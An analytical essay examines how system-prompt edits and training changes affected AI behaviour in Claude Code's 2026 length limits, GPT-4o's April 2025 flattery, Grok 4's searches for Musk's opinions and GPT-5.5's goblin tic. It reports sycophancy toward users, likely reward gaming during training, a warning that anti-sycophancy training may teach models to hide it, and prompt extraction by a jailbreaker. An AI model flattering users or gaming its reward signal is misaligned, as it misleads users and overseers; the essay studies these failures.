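One possible reason is that the employees' prompt differed from the public one. Breunig found two versions of the section on how much to write. The employees' version told the model that it was "writing for a person, not logging to a console" and should assume that this person could not see most of its work. The public version said "Go straight to the point" and "Be extra concise", and another public line asked for short responses. The same limit could have been harmless in the employees' prompt but excessive in the public one, which already asked for brevity several times. On 2 April, in *Claude Code Prompt Patcher*, the user roman01la (2026) counted 15 to 20 places where Claude Code's prompts told the model to be minimal, against three or four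 that told it to be thorough. roman01la was offering a program to rewrite those prompts, so the count was hardly neutral, but the lines Breunig lists also lean toward brevity.

This is an inference from the leaked code, and the public prompt may have changed again before 16 April. Anthropic says only that the line hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", which it does not name.

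### Two other faults in the same weeks

Users had been complaining about Claude Code for about six weeks by the time the limits went live. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three changes, and only the last was a prompt edit.

| What Anthropic changed | In effect | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | The model thought less before acting |
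| Deleted old reasoning from sessions left idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeated the deletion at every turn |
| Added the length limits to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Coding quality fell |

The reasoning effort setting controls how long the model thinks, and more thinking makes it slower. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, so the company made it the default and told users about the change inside the program. Most users kept the new default, although they could switch back.

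The second fault was an ordinary programming error. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history so that the model can refer to its reasons for earlier edits. When a user came back after an hour's break, the software was supposed to drop the old reasoning once, to make the session cheaper and quicker to resume. Instead, it deleted all but the latest block of reasoning at every turn until the session ended, leaving the model with less and less record of its own decisions. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The repeated deletions also forced Anthropic's servers to reprocess the history each time, which probably explains why some users ran out of their allowance early.

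For the public, the length limits didn't overlap with either of the other faults, so they can't explain the complaints of March and early April. They were live for only four days, and their effect was hard to notice because complaints had become normal. Somebody who reported bad work on 17 April might have been running an older version that still had the deletion bug, getting used to a new model, or affected by the limits. Claude Code also changed almost daily, and Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists new versions on both 17 and 18 April.

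The three changes also affected different people. Lower effort hurt those who kept the default, the bug hurt those who took long breaks, and the limits affected users of Opus 4.7 and the two older models. Together, the reports looked to Anthropic like "broad, inconsistent degradation". Its staff could not reproduce the problems at first. An internal experiment and an unrelated change to how the program displayed thinking had masked the bug.

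In April, before Anthropic had found the causes, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, answered a detailed complaint by saying that one recent change only hid the model's thinking and did not affect the thinking itself. That may well have been true of that change, but it did not account for the sessions in which the bug was making reasoning disappear.

Users could not easily tell from their own work either whether Claude Code had got worse. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a Hacker News discussion of Anthropic's statement, one user describes asking Claude several times for a plan for the same small app. The first plan was excellent, the next few were far worse and the last was good again, although the settings had not changed. A user accustomed to that much variation would not notice a loss of a few per cent.

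InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had moved from researching first towards editing first. The audit shows a decline but doesn't identify its cause, because lower effort or lost reasoning would explain the change at least as well as a word limit.

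### What the ablation measured

Anthropic found the harmful line by removing parts of the system prompt and measuring the effect. It used a broader set of evaluations (fixed sets of scored tasks) than it had used before the release.

Suppose a developer has a prompt of four lines and 1,000 programming tasks, each with an automatic check that the finished code passes or fails. The developer runs all the tasks with the full prompt, then again with each line missing in turn. The results might look like this:

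| Hypothetical prompt | Tasks solved out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| All four lines | 700 |
| Without "Run the tests before you finish" | 640 |
| Without "Don't add comments" | 702 |
| Without "Give file names" | 697 |
| Without the length limits | 730 |

The line about running tests raises the score by 60 tasks, and the next two lines hardly change it. Removing the length limits raises it by 30, or three in every hundred tasks. Nobody could have detected this effect from the score of 700 alone.

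Anthropic reports that one evaluation "showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and 4.7". Results vary from run to run, so the strength of this evidence depends partly on the number of tasks. If every task in the example had a 70 per cent chance of success, two runs with exactly the same prompt would differ by 30 tasks or more about one time in seven. If each task were tried ten times, a gap of the same percentage would be very unlikely to arise by chance. With 100 tasks and one attempt at each, a 3 per cent drop is only three tasks and is very weak evidence. Anthropic does not give the number of tasks or attempts, or say whether it means three percentage points, as in the example, or 3 per cent of the earlier score, which would be 22 tasks out of 730.

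Testing many lines on many evaluations can also produce false alarms. Twenty lines and ten evaluations make 200 comparisons, and a few will probably show a drop by chance. The best reason to believe the length limit caused a real drop is that the drop appeared in both models, which would be unlikely by chance.

If the drop was real, the line lowered the score on that evaluation while the rest of the prompt was in place. InfoQ's description, "a 3% quality drop", is broader than that. Evaluations before the release had found no problem, and Anthropic mentions a drop on only one of the later ones. Anthropic also lists a third model, Sonnet 4.6, as affected but gives no figure for it.

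The average could also hide a much larger loss on some kinds of work. If one task in ten is long and difficult, and the limits reduce the success rate on those tasks from 60 to 30 per cent without affecting the others, the overall score falls by three points. Most users would notice nothing, but the few who needed the assistant for long, difficult tasks would find it much worse.

Anthropic's statement leaves unclear how much this line was to blame. Anthropic says that a single addition to the prompt had an "outsized effect", but also that the addition did harm in combination with other changes. Both can be true, since the line might have been harmless in a different prompt. Anthropic does not report testing this by adding the limits to a prompt without the other changes.

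### Why a limit on words might lead to worse code

The instruction was about what Claude wrote to the user and did not mention code. Anthropic does not explain how it could have affected the code, so any explanation is inference.

The most likely explanation is that the text between tool calls serves as working notes. Everything the model writes becomes part of the context for its later steps. Suppose the garden shop's programmer asks Claude Code to fix the wrong delivery date. After reading several files, the model might write that orders placed on Sundays go through a second function, that the checkout page and the confirmation email both use it, and that two existing tests expect the wrong date. That takes more than 25 words, so under the limit the model might write only "Found the Sunday bug. Fixing it now." Twenty steps later, with no note about the email, it might fix the checkout page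 but not the email.

The contents of files the model read earlier may no longer be in its context. In the leaked code, Breunig found a setting that saves space by clearing all but the five most recent tool results. The prompt therefore told the model to "write down any important information you might need later" in its response. A model that also has to stay under 25 words can't always do this. The model also became forgetful when a bug deleted some of its earlier reasoning, which is further evidence that it depends on its own earlier text.

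But the bug removed the model's thinking, which is separate from the text it writes for the user. The length limits did not mention thinking, so the model could have kept its notes there. Anthropic also seems to have considered the text between tool calls unnecessary. zhanghandong quotes another part of the leaked code, which instructs helper copies of the model that take over part of a job: "Do NOT emit text between tool calls." The helpers were to report once, at the end. If Anthropic thought they could work without that text, a limit of 25 words may have seemed generous, although a helper usually has a narrower task and less to remember.

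The length limit could have done considerable damage while saving only 1.2 per cent of output, because most of what a coding assistant produces is code and thinking. If the notes between steps made up 5 per cent of the output, that saving would remove about a quarter of them. The saving was also relative to a prompt that already asked for concise text.

A different explanation is that the model applies a demand for short messages to the work itself. Cursor, a rival coding assistant, has a line in its prompt telling the model to write "HIGH-VERBOSITY code" even if the user has asked for concise communication. nilenso's *Weird system prompt artefacts* (2026) infers that models confuse being concise with writing minimal code, and that Cursor added the line to prevent this. The same confusion in Claude Code could mean fewer checks, or a repair that covers only the most obvious case. It would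 be a less literal reading of the limits than cutting the notes, since they set a length for messages only. (A further possibility, that each added instruction makes the others harder to follow, is a matter for controlled experiments.)

The exception for tasks that require more detail did not prevent the harm. zhanghandong notes that it covered only the final reply, and thought this sensible because a model between two steps should usually just take the next one. But it meant that on a hard task the model could write at length only in its final reply. If the evaluation scored only the finished code, the 100-word limit on that reply can hardly have mattered, since the model had already written the code. The 25-word limit on text between steps would then be the more probable cause. Anthropic does not say that it tested the two limits separately.

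Extending the exception to the notes might not have been enough either, because the model would have had to recognise that a task needed more detail before it knew how hard the task was. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu describes a similar weakness in other lines. The team found instructions in its prompt that were right about 90 per cent of the time, but the model received them every time. One told the model always to verify changes to the visible part of a website, even if the user only wanted a quick change to some wording.

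### Requests for brevity after the revert

Anthropic reverted the prompt in the version it released on 20 April, and later promised broader tests for every change to it. Some users still found Claude Code too terse. According to InfoQ, one Reddit user reported that the prompt still contained instructions about verbosity after the revert. The user argued that "short and concise" led Claude to skip rereading its source material, and that "don't narrate deliberation" led it to skip the written checks that would have exposed mistakes.

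This does not necessarily mean that Anthropic failed to remove the limits. The phrase "short and concise" was already in the public prompt that Breunig described in early April, before the numerical limits reached the public, so removing the limits would have left it in place. The user may well have been right that the remaining lines were harmful, but nobody had measured their effect the way Anthropic had measured the effect of the limits.

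The same user wrote a script to counteract five bad habits at once, which ran before Claude edited a file or started a helper. InfoQ goes too far in taking the reported improvement as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis, because the script also targeted habits that the user blamed on training and on the instructions for the file-reading tool. If the script worked after Anthropic had removed the limits, the improvement is better evidence that something else was still wrong.

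Anthropic continued to ask for brevity. Willison noticed that, with Opus 4.7, the separate prompt for Claude's chat product began asking for "focused and concise" replies. The request included a reason (long replies can overwhelm people) but no numerical limit. In July, Anthropic announced in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that it had removed over 80 per cent of Claude Code's system prompt for its more advanced models. Wu told Willison that older models still receive the full prompt because they have less judgement to fall back on when an instruction is missing.

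## April 2025: ChatGPT's flattery is first blamed on the system prompt

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI moved ChatGPT's users to a new version of GPT-4o. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that the company promised a more intuitive model that was better at science and mathematics and at deciding what to remember about users. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the update had improved the model's personality but admitted that the model "glazes too much" ("glazing" is slang for flattery).

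Users soon posted examples. When one described a joke business selling excrement on a stick, ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). Another user pretended to have paranoid delusions, and ChatGPT praised the user's clarity and self-trust. Connor Leahy, an AI safety researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, said at least ten times as many "universal theories of intelligence and consciousness" as usual were arriving by email each day.

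This behaviour is usually called sycophancy, which includes agreeing with users too readily as well as flattering them. OpenAI later wrote that the new version had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the system prompt late on Sunday and began rolling back to the earlier model on Monday.

### The sentence that seemed to explain it

Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, announced the Sunday night fix on X. He wrote that OpenAI had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had found an antidote. "System message" is another name for a system prompt. OpenAI doesn't publish ChatGPT's prompts, so Willison (2025) asked in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* whether anybody had extracted the text from before and after the fix. A user known as Pliny, who specialises in getting chatbots to break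 their rules, had both versions.

OpenAI replaced instructions for ChatGPT to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe" with instructions to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Willison introduced the old text as "the system prompt that caused the sycophancy".

It was reasonable to suspect the system prompt. Someone excited about a business idea wants an excited reply, and a model that follows the instruction literally will give one. (That July, xAI blamed a similar instruction, to reflect the tone of a post, for part of Grok's behaviour.) An employee had also publicly blamed the system prompt, and outsiders could read it but could not inspect the training.

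If the sentence led ChatGPT to match the user's mood, that would explain why it fuelled anger. It explains less well why ChatGPT praised people who asked neutral questions. When the Fortune reporter Sharon Goldman asked for feedback on ideas for an outline, presumably in more neutral terms, ChatGPT called the material "amazing" and "absolutely pivotal".

On 30 April Willison (2025) wrote that OpenAI had not confirmed whether removing the phrase was part of the fix, but that "in the absence of a denial I've decided to believe that's what happened". Willison was literally right, since the new prompt did lack the phrase, but that doesn't show that the phrase had caused the flattery.

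*OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) brought the theory to a wider audience on 1 May. It quoted Pliny's two texts and called the older one "the problematic system prompt". Goldman added that the problem probably went deeper than a few words. OpenAI had already published a short statement pointing to training.

### What OpenAI blamed instead

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term user feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it explained how this could have changed the model.

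In the last stage of training, called reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to sample requests. Software scores each reply, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

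Suppose a customer tells the garden shop's bot that he is about to spend his savings on an apple orchard in a windowless cellar. The bot can honestly warn him that the trees will die, or flatter him by praising his vision. The main signal gives the honest reply 8 points and the flattering reply 5, while the thumbs signal gives them 4 and 9. If the thumbs signal counts for a fifth of the total, the honest reply wins by 7.2 to 5.8. If the company then adds two more signals with the same scores as the thumbs signal, each also worth a fifth, the flattering reply wins by 7.4 to 5.6, even though any one of the three signals alone would have left the honest reply ahead.

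These figures are invented, and the other changes in OpenAI's update, such as those involving memory and fresher data, may not have been reward signals. But the figures show how changes that each "looked beneficial individually" could together have made ChatGPT too flattering, as OpenAI thinks may have happened.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, suggested that sycophancy probably arises in part because the person who rates a reply is also the person who asked the question (quoted in Lambert, 2025, *Sycophancy and the art of the model*). People are poor judges of replies about their own affairs. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on this kind of training, adds that people press thumbs-down out of frustration, but that it is less obvious who regularly presses thumbs-up. He suspects that OpenAI trained a second model to predict these ratings and that GPT-4o then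 learned to score well on its predictions, which would have been easier than scoring well on the main training signal. OpenAI has not confirmed that detail.

OpenAI's explanation is better supported than the theory about the phrase, but it isn't proven either. The company calls it an "early assessment" and has not published a test in which it retrained the model without the thumbs signal and measured how much less it flattered people. OpenAI says the rollback restored more balanced behaviour, but that only suggests the update as a whole was responsible, not which change within it.

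### Comparing the wrong two prompts

In an update to his post, Willison reported that OpenAI had confirmed that the phrase was not the cause. He added that other observers said the phrase had been in the prompt for much longer.

The extracted prompts support those observers' account. GPT-4o was already outputting the sentence about the user's vibe on 27 March, four weeks before the update. A copy of a prompt for two other OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, dated 16 April and published on Pliny's GitHub account (elder-plinius, 2025), contains almost the same sentence. Different models are unlikely to have hallucinated such similar wording weeks apart.

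A sentence that was in the system prompt both before and during the failure can't by itself explain why the failure began. Comparing Pliny's two texts couldn't show that the sentence was already there, because both texts came from after the update. One was the prompt in use while ChatGPT was flattering people, and the other was the prompt OpenAI wrote to stop it, so the differences between them show how OpenAI tried to fix the problem. To find out what had changed when the flattery started, Willison would have needed a prompt from before 24 April.

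The March and late April prompts have practically the same instructions about vibe and tone. They differ in the passage on follow-up questions, where the later version allows at most one very simple question. OpenAI may have made that edit at the launch or at some other time in those four weeks. If it was part of the launch, McLaughlin may have had it in mind, but it is hard to see how a limit on questions would make a model praise a business selling excrement.

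Even comparing the right two versions of the system prompt would only have identified possible causes. It would not have shown that the model had also changed, which can make an old instruction harmful. "Match the user's vibe" might have had only a mild effect on GPT-4o in March, but made it share users' every enthusiasm after a month of being rewarded for pleasing people. OpenAI's denial counts against this, but the company has given no measurements, and its account of 2 May doesn't mention the phrase.

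The repair doesn't show whether the old system prompt caused the flattery either, because it removed old instructions and added an order against flattery at the same time. CL4R1T4S's *ChatGPT Personality v2 Change* (2025), the file in which Pliny put the two texts, shows that OpenAI replaced four sentences about adapting to the user with three that included this order. OpenAI also reworded the lines about follow-up questions and images. If ChatGPT became less flattering on Monday, the new order alone may have been the reason, since a model can obey an order not to flatter whatever caused its flattery.

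### Testing the prompt and the weights separately

Four test runs would have shown whether the flattery came from the new prompt or the new weights. A tester would give the same 100 bad business plans to the old and new weights, each with the old and new prompt, and count the replies that endorse the plan. The figures in the table are invented for illustration.

| Bad plans endorsed, out of 100 (invented) | Old prompt, "match the user's vibe" | New prompt, "avoid … sycophantic flattery" |
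|---|---|---|
| Old weights, before 24 April | 10 | 5 |
| New weights, from the April update | 60 | 35 |

In this example, the new weights are mainly to blame. With the old prompt, the model gives only 10 endorsements on the old weights but 60 on the new ones. The new prompt then lowers the number to 35, a drop that users would notice and might take as proof that the old prompt had been the cause.

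If the old prompt alone had caused the flattery, the figures would be high with that prompt and low with the other, whichever weights the tester used. If only the old prompt with the new weights gave a high figure, the flattery would have needed both, and OpenAI could have fixed it by changing either one. To test the suspected phrase, the tester would need a fifth run, using the new weights and the old prompt with only that phrase removed.

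The result also depends on what the tester counts. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman that a company trying to teach its model not to be sycophantic might instead teach it not to be sycophantic "when it'll be obvious". A tester who counted compliments could then find fewer of them while the model kept approving bad plans in a more sober tone.

OpenAI had both sets of weights and could have run all of this. Outsiders could probably have run part of it. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's API model chatgpt-4o-latest always pointed to the version then in ChatGPT. For a few days, anyone with an account could have sent bad ideas to the new weights with either of Pliny's prompts, or with neither. After the rollback, the same name presumably pointed to the old weights again, so a tester who had kept the questions could have filled in the rest of the table.

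ChatGPT's users may have met all four combinations of old and new weights with old and new prompts within a week. They had the old weights and the old prompt until 24 April, then the new weights with essentially the old prompt until Sunday night, and then the new weights with the new prompt until the rollback reached them. It is less certain that they also had the old weights with a changed prompt. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company "also adjusted the system prompt for the model that remained in production", which seems to mean that the old weights had a changed prompt after the rollback. Willison had called the prompt fix a temporary workaround, so either some of it stayed or OpenAI wrote another.

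Nobody published counts for any of these periods, and users' impressions are a poor substitute because by Monday they were looking for flattery. Still, the change from the first period to the second is informative, because the weights changed and complaints multiplied while the instructions about tone stayed the same, as far as the extracted copies show.

### How much a prompt could repair

Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, doubted the prompt explanation while it was still popular. On 29 April The Decoder reported his view that once a company has trained a model to be sycophantic, the trait is in the weights and a prompt change can't simply switch it off. His diagnosis was good, though a prompt change could still reduce the sycophancy. OpenAI says it changed the prompt on Sunday to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly", but still went ahead with the rollback the next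 day.

Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, made a similar point when she answered questions on Reddit hours after the rollback. According to VentureBeat, she said system prompts can shape a model's tone but are too blunt to make it reliably good at something like disagreeing gracefully. The new prompt's instruction to avoid "ungrounded" flattery has this weakness, because the model still has to judge which praise a plan deserves, and its training had just taught it to be generous with praise.

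OpenAI trained GPT-5, released that August, to be less sycophantic by scoring its replies for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic replies were 69 per cent less common for free users and 75 per cent less common for paying users. OpenAI writes that prompts have "a more limited impact" than changes in this stage of training. These reductions are large, but GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, and OpenAI gives no score for the prompt it wrote that Sunday night.

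## Prompt lines added as repairs: Grok 4 and the Codex ban on goblins

OpenAI's Sunday-night edit to ChatGPT's prompt was meant to mitigate a fault in the weights until the company could replace them. xAI tried the same kind of repair in July 2025, adding lines to the prompt to stop Grok 4 from consulting Elon Musk's opinions. OpenAI did so again in April 2026 to stop its newest model from repeatedly mentioning goblins. Both companies traced the behaviour to the model rather than to a faulty prompt edit.

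### Grok 4 looks up Musk's opinion

xAI launched Grok 4 the day after it shut down the bot on X. Jeremy Howard, a data scientist, asked the new model whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and told it to answer in one word. Gizmodo's *Researchers Find Grok 4 Checking Elon Musk's Opinions Before Answering Sensitive Questions* describes what happened on his screen. A caption appeared, "Considering Elon Musk's views", and Grok went through 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages before it answered "Israel". According to MacRumors' *Grok 4 Truth-Seeking AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics*, 54 of those 64 sources concerned Musk's views, so most of the web pages must have been about him too.

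Willison (2025) reports in *Grok* that he got the same behaviour on his first attempt. Grok's displayed reasoning included statements that it had no personal opinions and that a search might help. It then searched X for posts from Musk's account about Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas, because his stance "could provide context, given his influence". Another user's screenshot, quoted in Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion*, shows more explicit reasoning: "As Grok, built by xAI, alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered."

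Willison got Grok to recite its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that Grok had been instructed to follow him. Grok may have left something out, but the prompt allowed it to reveal its instructions to anyone who asked, which xAI probably wouldn't have permitted if it had something to hide in them.

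The prompt did tell Grok to look for sources representing all parties when a controversial question needed a search. Grok was not following this instruction, since five out of six sources it collected concerned one man's views.

Grok's response depended heavily on the wording of the question. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, Grok ran five searches, ignored the one-word limit and produced a long answer with a comparison table. Even with the original wording, Grok didn't always look up Musk's views. One user saw it search for its own earlier statements instead and answer "Palestine".

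### xAI's explanation and the added lines

xAI gave its explanation on 15 July, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). Asked "What do you think?", the model reasons that as an AI it has no opinion. It also knows that it is Grok 4 and that xAI built it, so it searches for what xAI or Musk might have said, in order to align itself with the company. Willison had guessed much the same four days earlier.

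If that is right, the prompt did play a small part. It began "You are Grok 4 built by xAI", which looks harmless, but the model had learned elsewhere who owned xAI. It would have been interesting to test the prompt without those words, but xAI reported no such test.

The displayed reasoning supports xAI's account, although it may not include everything that influenced the model. xAI had also been steering Grok's training politically, which could have taught it to treat Musk as an authority. The company itself attributed the fault to the model and used the prompt lines as a temporary measure. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that on 13 July a developer wrote in a prompt comment that Grok's deference was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and promised a fix to the underlying model.

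The same statement described another problem. Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for it, the model searched the web and found the viral meme in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". xAI had deleted the instructions it blamed for that episode, but the jokes and news reports were still online and appeared in the new model's search results.

xAI ended up with several repair lines, here in paraphrase:

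| Behaviour | What the line told Grok |
|---|---|
| Adopting the views of Musk or xAI | Answer from independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok |
| Looking itself up | Don't trust outside sources about your identity, behaviour or preferences, and avoid searching for them |
| Finding old Grok posts in searches | Reject any that are inappropriate or vulgar |
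| Answering political questions in a form the user dictates | You may ignore the user's restrictions and give a non-partisan view |

The rule about old posts comes from the copy of the prompt that Kröger and Barkett used in their experiments. The permission to ignore a user's restrictions is in *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), a copy on GitHub. This permission would let Grok disobey a user who demands a one-word answer about Israel and Palestine.

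The same copy already has the rule against Grok looking itself up, but not the one that names Musk. Whom Grok supports in a war is arguably one of its "preferences", so xAI may have hoped the general rule would stop the searches for Musk as well. xAI added the more specific line within two days, which suggests the general one was not enough.

xAI later added "even when asked" to the instruction to avoid searching. It gave no reason, but the most likely one is that users were telling Grok to look itself up and Grok was doing so. The original line didn't specify whether the general rule still applied when a user directly asked for a search, and a model could reasonably treat such a request as an exception.

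The longer version closes that gap by making the rule cruder. The line was meant to keep out a meme, but its wording also excludes accurate reporting. If a user asks why Grok praised Hitler in July and tells it to check the news, the question is about Grok's behaviour, so a model that follows the rule literally must answer from its own knowledge instead of searching. xAI's apology and the press reports would be much better sources than Grok itself, which in May had given several incompatible accounts of its own behaviour within days.

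The line about Musk has a different weakness. Like the February instruction to ignore his critics, it restricts the sources Grok may use but not the opinions it may give. A model that had absorbed Musk's opinions in training could repeat them without a search and present them as its independent analysis. The line also ends by telling Grok to provide its "own reasoned perspective" if asked about "such preferences". Read literally, this means Grok should give its own view even when a user only wants to know what Musk thinks about Gaza.

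### Whether the Grok repair held

The Decoder reported in its headline that Grok 4 was "no longer searching" for Musk's views. xAI said only that it had changed the prompts "to mitigate" the problem and would make further adjustments as needed. The change would have been easy to test because Grok displayed its searches, but xAI published no count of how often Grok searched for Musk's views with and without the new line.

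In November 2025 Grok again flattered its owner. eWeek's *Elon Musk Tops Every Grok Matchup, No Matter the Prompt* (2025) describes it telling X users that Musk outdid LeBron James, Mike Tyson and Tom Cruise. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", according to Know Your Meme's *Grok 4.1 Glazing Elon Musk*, and users were certainly baiting the bot with absurd comparisons. This is poor evidence that the July repair had failed, because xAI had just released a new model, Grok 4.1, and praising Musk is a different problem from looking up his opinions. But a prompt line that forbids reliance on Musk's stated beliefs does not address a model's bias towards him.

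### The goblins in GPT-5.5

Codex is OpenAI's programming assistant. In April 2026 OpenAI published code for Codex's command-line version that included the system prompt for GPT-5.5, then the company's newest model. Willison (2026) quotes one line from the prompt: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures". The line makes an exception for creatures that are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. It appears twice in a prompt of more than 3,500 words, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'*.

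Some users already knew why OpenAI had added the line, because GPT-5.5 had brought up goblins in their chats. It recommended camera equipment to one user for "filthy neon sparkle goblin mode", according to Techflie's *OpenAI really really really wants GPT 5.5 to stop randomly talking* (2026). Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* describes chat logs from Barron Roth, a Google employee, whose GPT-5.5 agent used "goblin" several times in one day, roughly as a person might say "thingy". Nick Pash, who works on Codex, told Roth that this was "indeed one of the reasons" for the line.

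OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit back to GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen it mention goblins a few times asked colleagues to include the word in their check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI wasn't much alarmed, because the words were still rare.

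Mentions of goblins rose more with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, each with its own system prompt. In the "Nerdy" prompt, OpenAI asked for a "playful and wise AI mentor" who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The published passages of that prompt don't mention creatures, yet Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins.

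If ChatGPT gave 100,000 responses containing 300 goblins, the 2,500 Nerdy responses would contain 200 of them, or eight per hundred. The other 97,500 would contain 100, or about one per thousand. Goblins were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the others, whatever the real totals were.

A playful prompt might explain some of this, but mentions of goblins had become more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training, specifically reinforcement learning, as with ChatGPT's flattery. That stage included a reward signal for sounding nerdy. Staff used Codex to compare replies to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2 per cent of the datasets they examined, the reward signal tended to score the replies containing either word higher.

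That figure is a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how much mentioning a goblin raised the score, and OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were. A signal with no preference for or against goblins would be expected to favour them in about half the datasets. Even a small preference, though, can have a large effect when training applies it repeatedly.

### How the habit spread beyond the Nerdy prompt

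OpenAI gave this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was in the context. But the model uses the same weights under every prompt, so training it under one can change its replies under others. OpenAI checked for this by counting creature words during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Without the prompt, the words were much rarer to begin with, but their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion as with it.

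A further stage of training probably made this worse. Companies often reuse a model's replies as training examples for the same model or its successor. If some of those replies mention goblins, a model trained on them will mention goblins more often, and its replies may become the examples for another round. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples used to train GPT-5.5. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. These findings explain the odd list of creatures in the Codex prompt.

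GPT-5.5 is the best evidence that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt. After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause. OpenAI added the ban after employees noticed the goblins while testing GPT-5.5 in Codex.

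Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, reproduced the problem in small open models. They trained the models to mention goblins under one system prompt, then measured how often they did so under others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely to other prompts. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, mentioned goblins in 60.1 per cent of replies under that prompt and in an average of 50.5 per cent under prompts it had not been trained with. A habit learned under a "Playful Mentor" prompt was mostly limited to that prompt, with a gap of about 62 percentage points between it and the rest.

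Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a default character, which a model adopts when it isn't assigned another and which also influences its behaviour under other prompts. Training under a prompt that evokes a similar character changes the default, so the new habit appears everywhere. Before training, the researchers measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state. Habits trained under prompts that moved it further tended to spread less (the correlation was 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other).

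The Nerdy prompt also described a playful mentor, so on this theory the goblin mentions should not have spread to replies without the prompt. Goblins did remain about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy replies as in the rest. But Zhao and colleagues measure the gap in percentage points, which can't be calculated from this ratio without rates that OpenAI doesn't give. Nearly all of ChatGPT's replies came without the Nerdy prompt, so even a slight spread to them meant that many people saw goblins.

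The order of training may explain the rest. When Zhao and colleagues first taught a model the goblin habit with no system prompt, then trained it on goblins again under another prompt, the average gap shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8. Reusing goblin-filled replies as general examples could have had a similar effect on GPT-5.5.

### What the ban achieved

OpenAI has not published any measurement of the ban's effect. It did publish a command that starts Codex without the lines containing "goblins", which removes both copies of the ban. Anyone could use it to compare how often Codex mentions the creatures with and without the ban.

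Arena, a site that compares models, counted creature words across OpenAI's models and found an increase in GPT-5.5. Arena had no instruction against gremlins, according to its statement quoted in the LessWrong post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*. Its count therefore covers GPT-5.5 without the ban, and there is no matching count from Codex with the ban. Techflie reports that after GPT-5.5 told the founder of a software company that it would not leave "a little perf gremlin running unattended", an OpenAI engineer replied, "I thought we fixed this sorry". It isn't clear whether the ban was in the context of that conversation.

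The LessWrong post also reports a small experiment. Its author asked OpenAI's models several questions, ten times each, with no system prompt and then with the whole Codex prompt. In conversations about fantasy and adventure, where goblins would fit the topic, GPT-5.5 mentioned none with or without the prompt. The author took such results as evidence against a cause in training, but they are much weaker evidence than OpenAI's own figures. If a model mentioned goblins in one reply in a hundred, ten replies would include no goblins about nine times out of ten. The author had also set the models to reason at length, and Techflie reports that Arena found the increase most noticeable without that setting.

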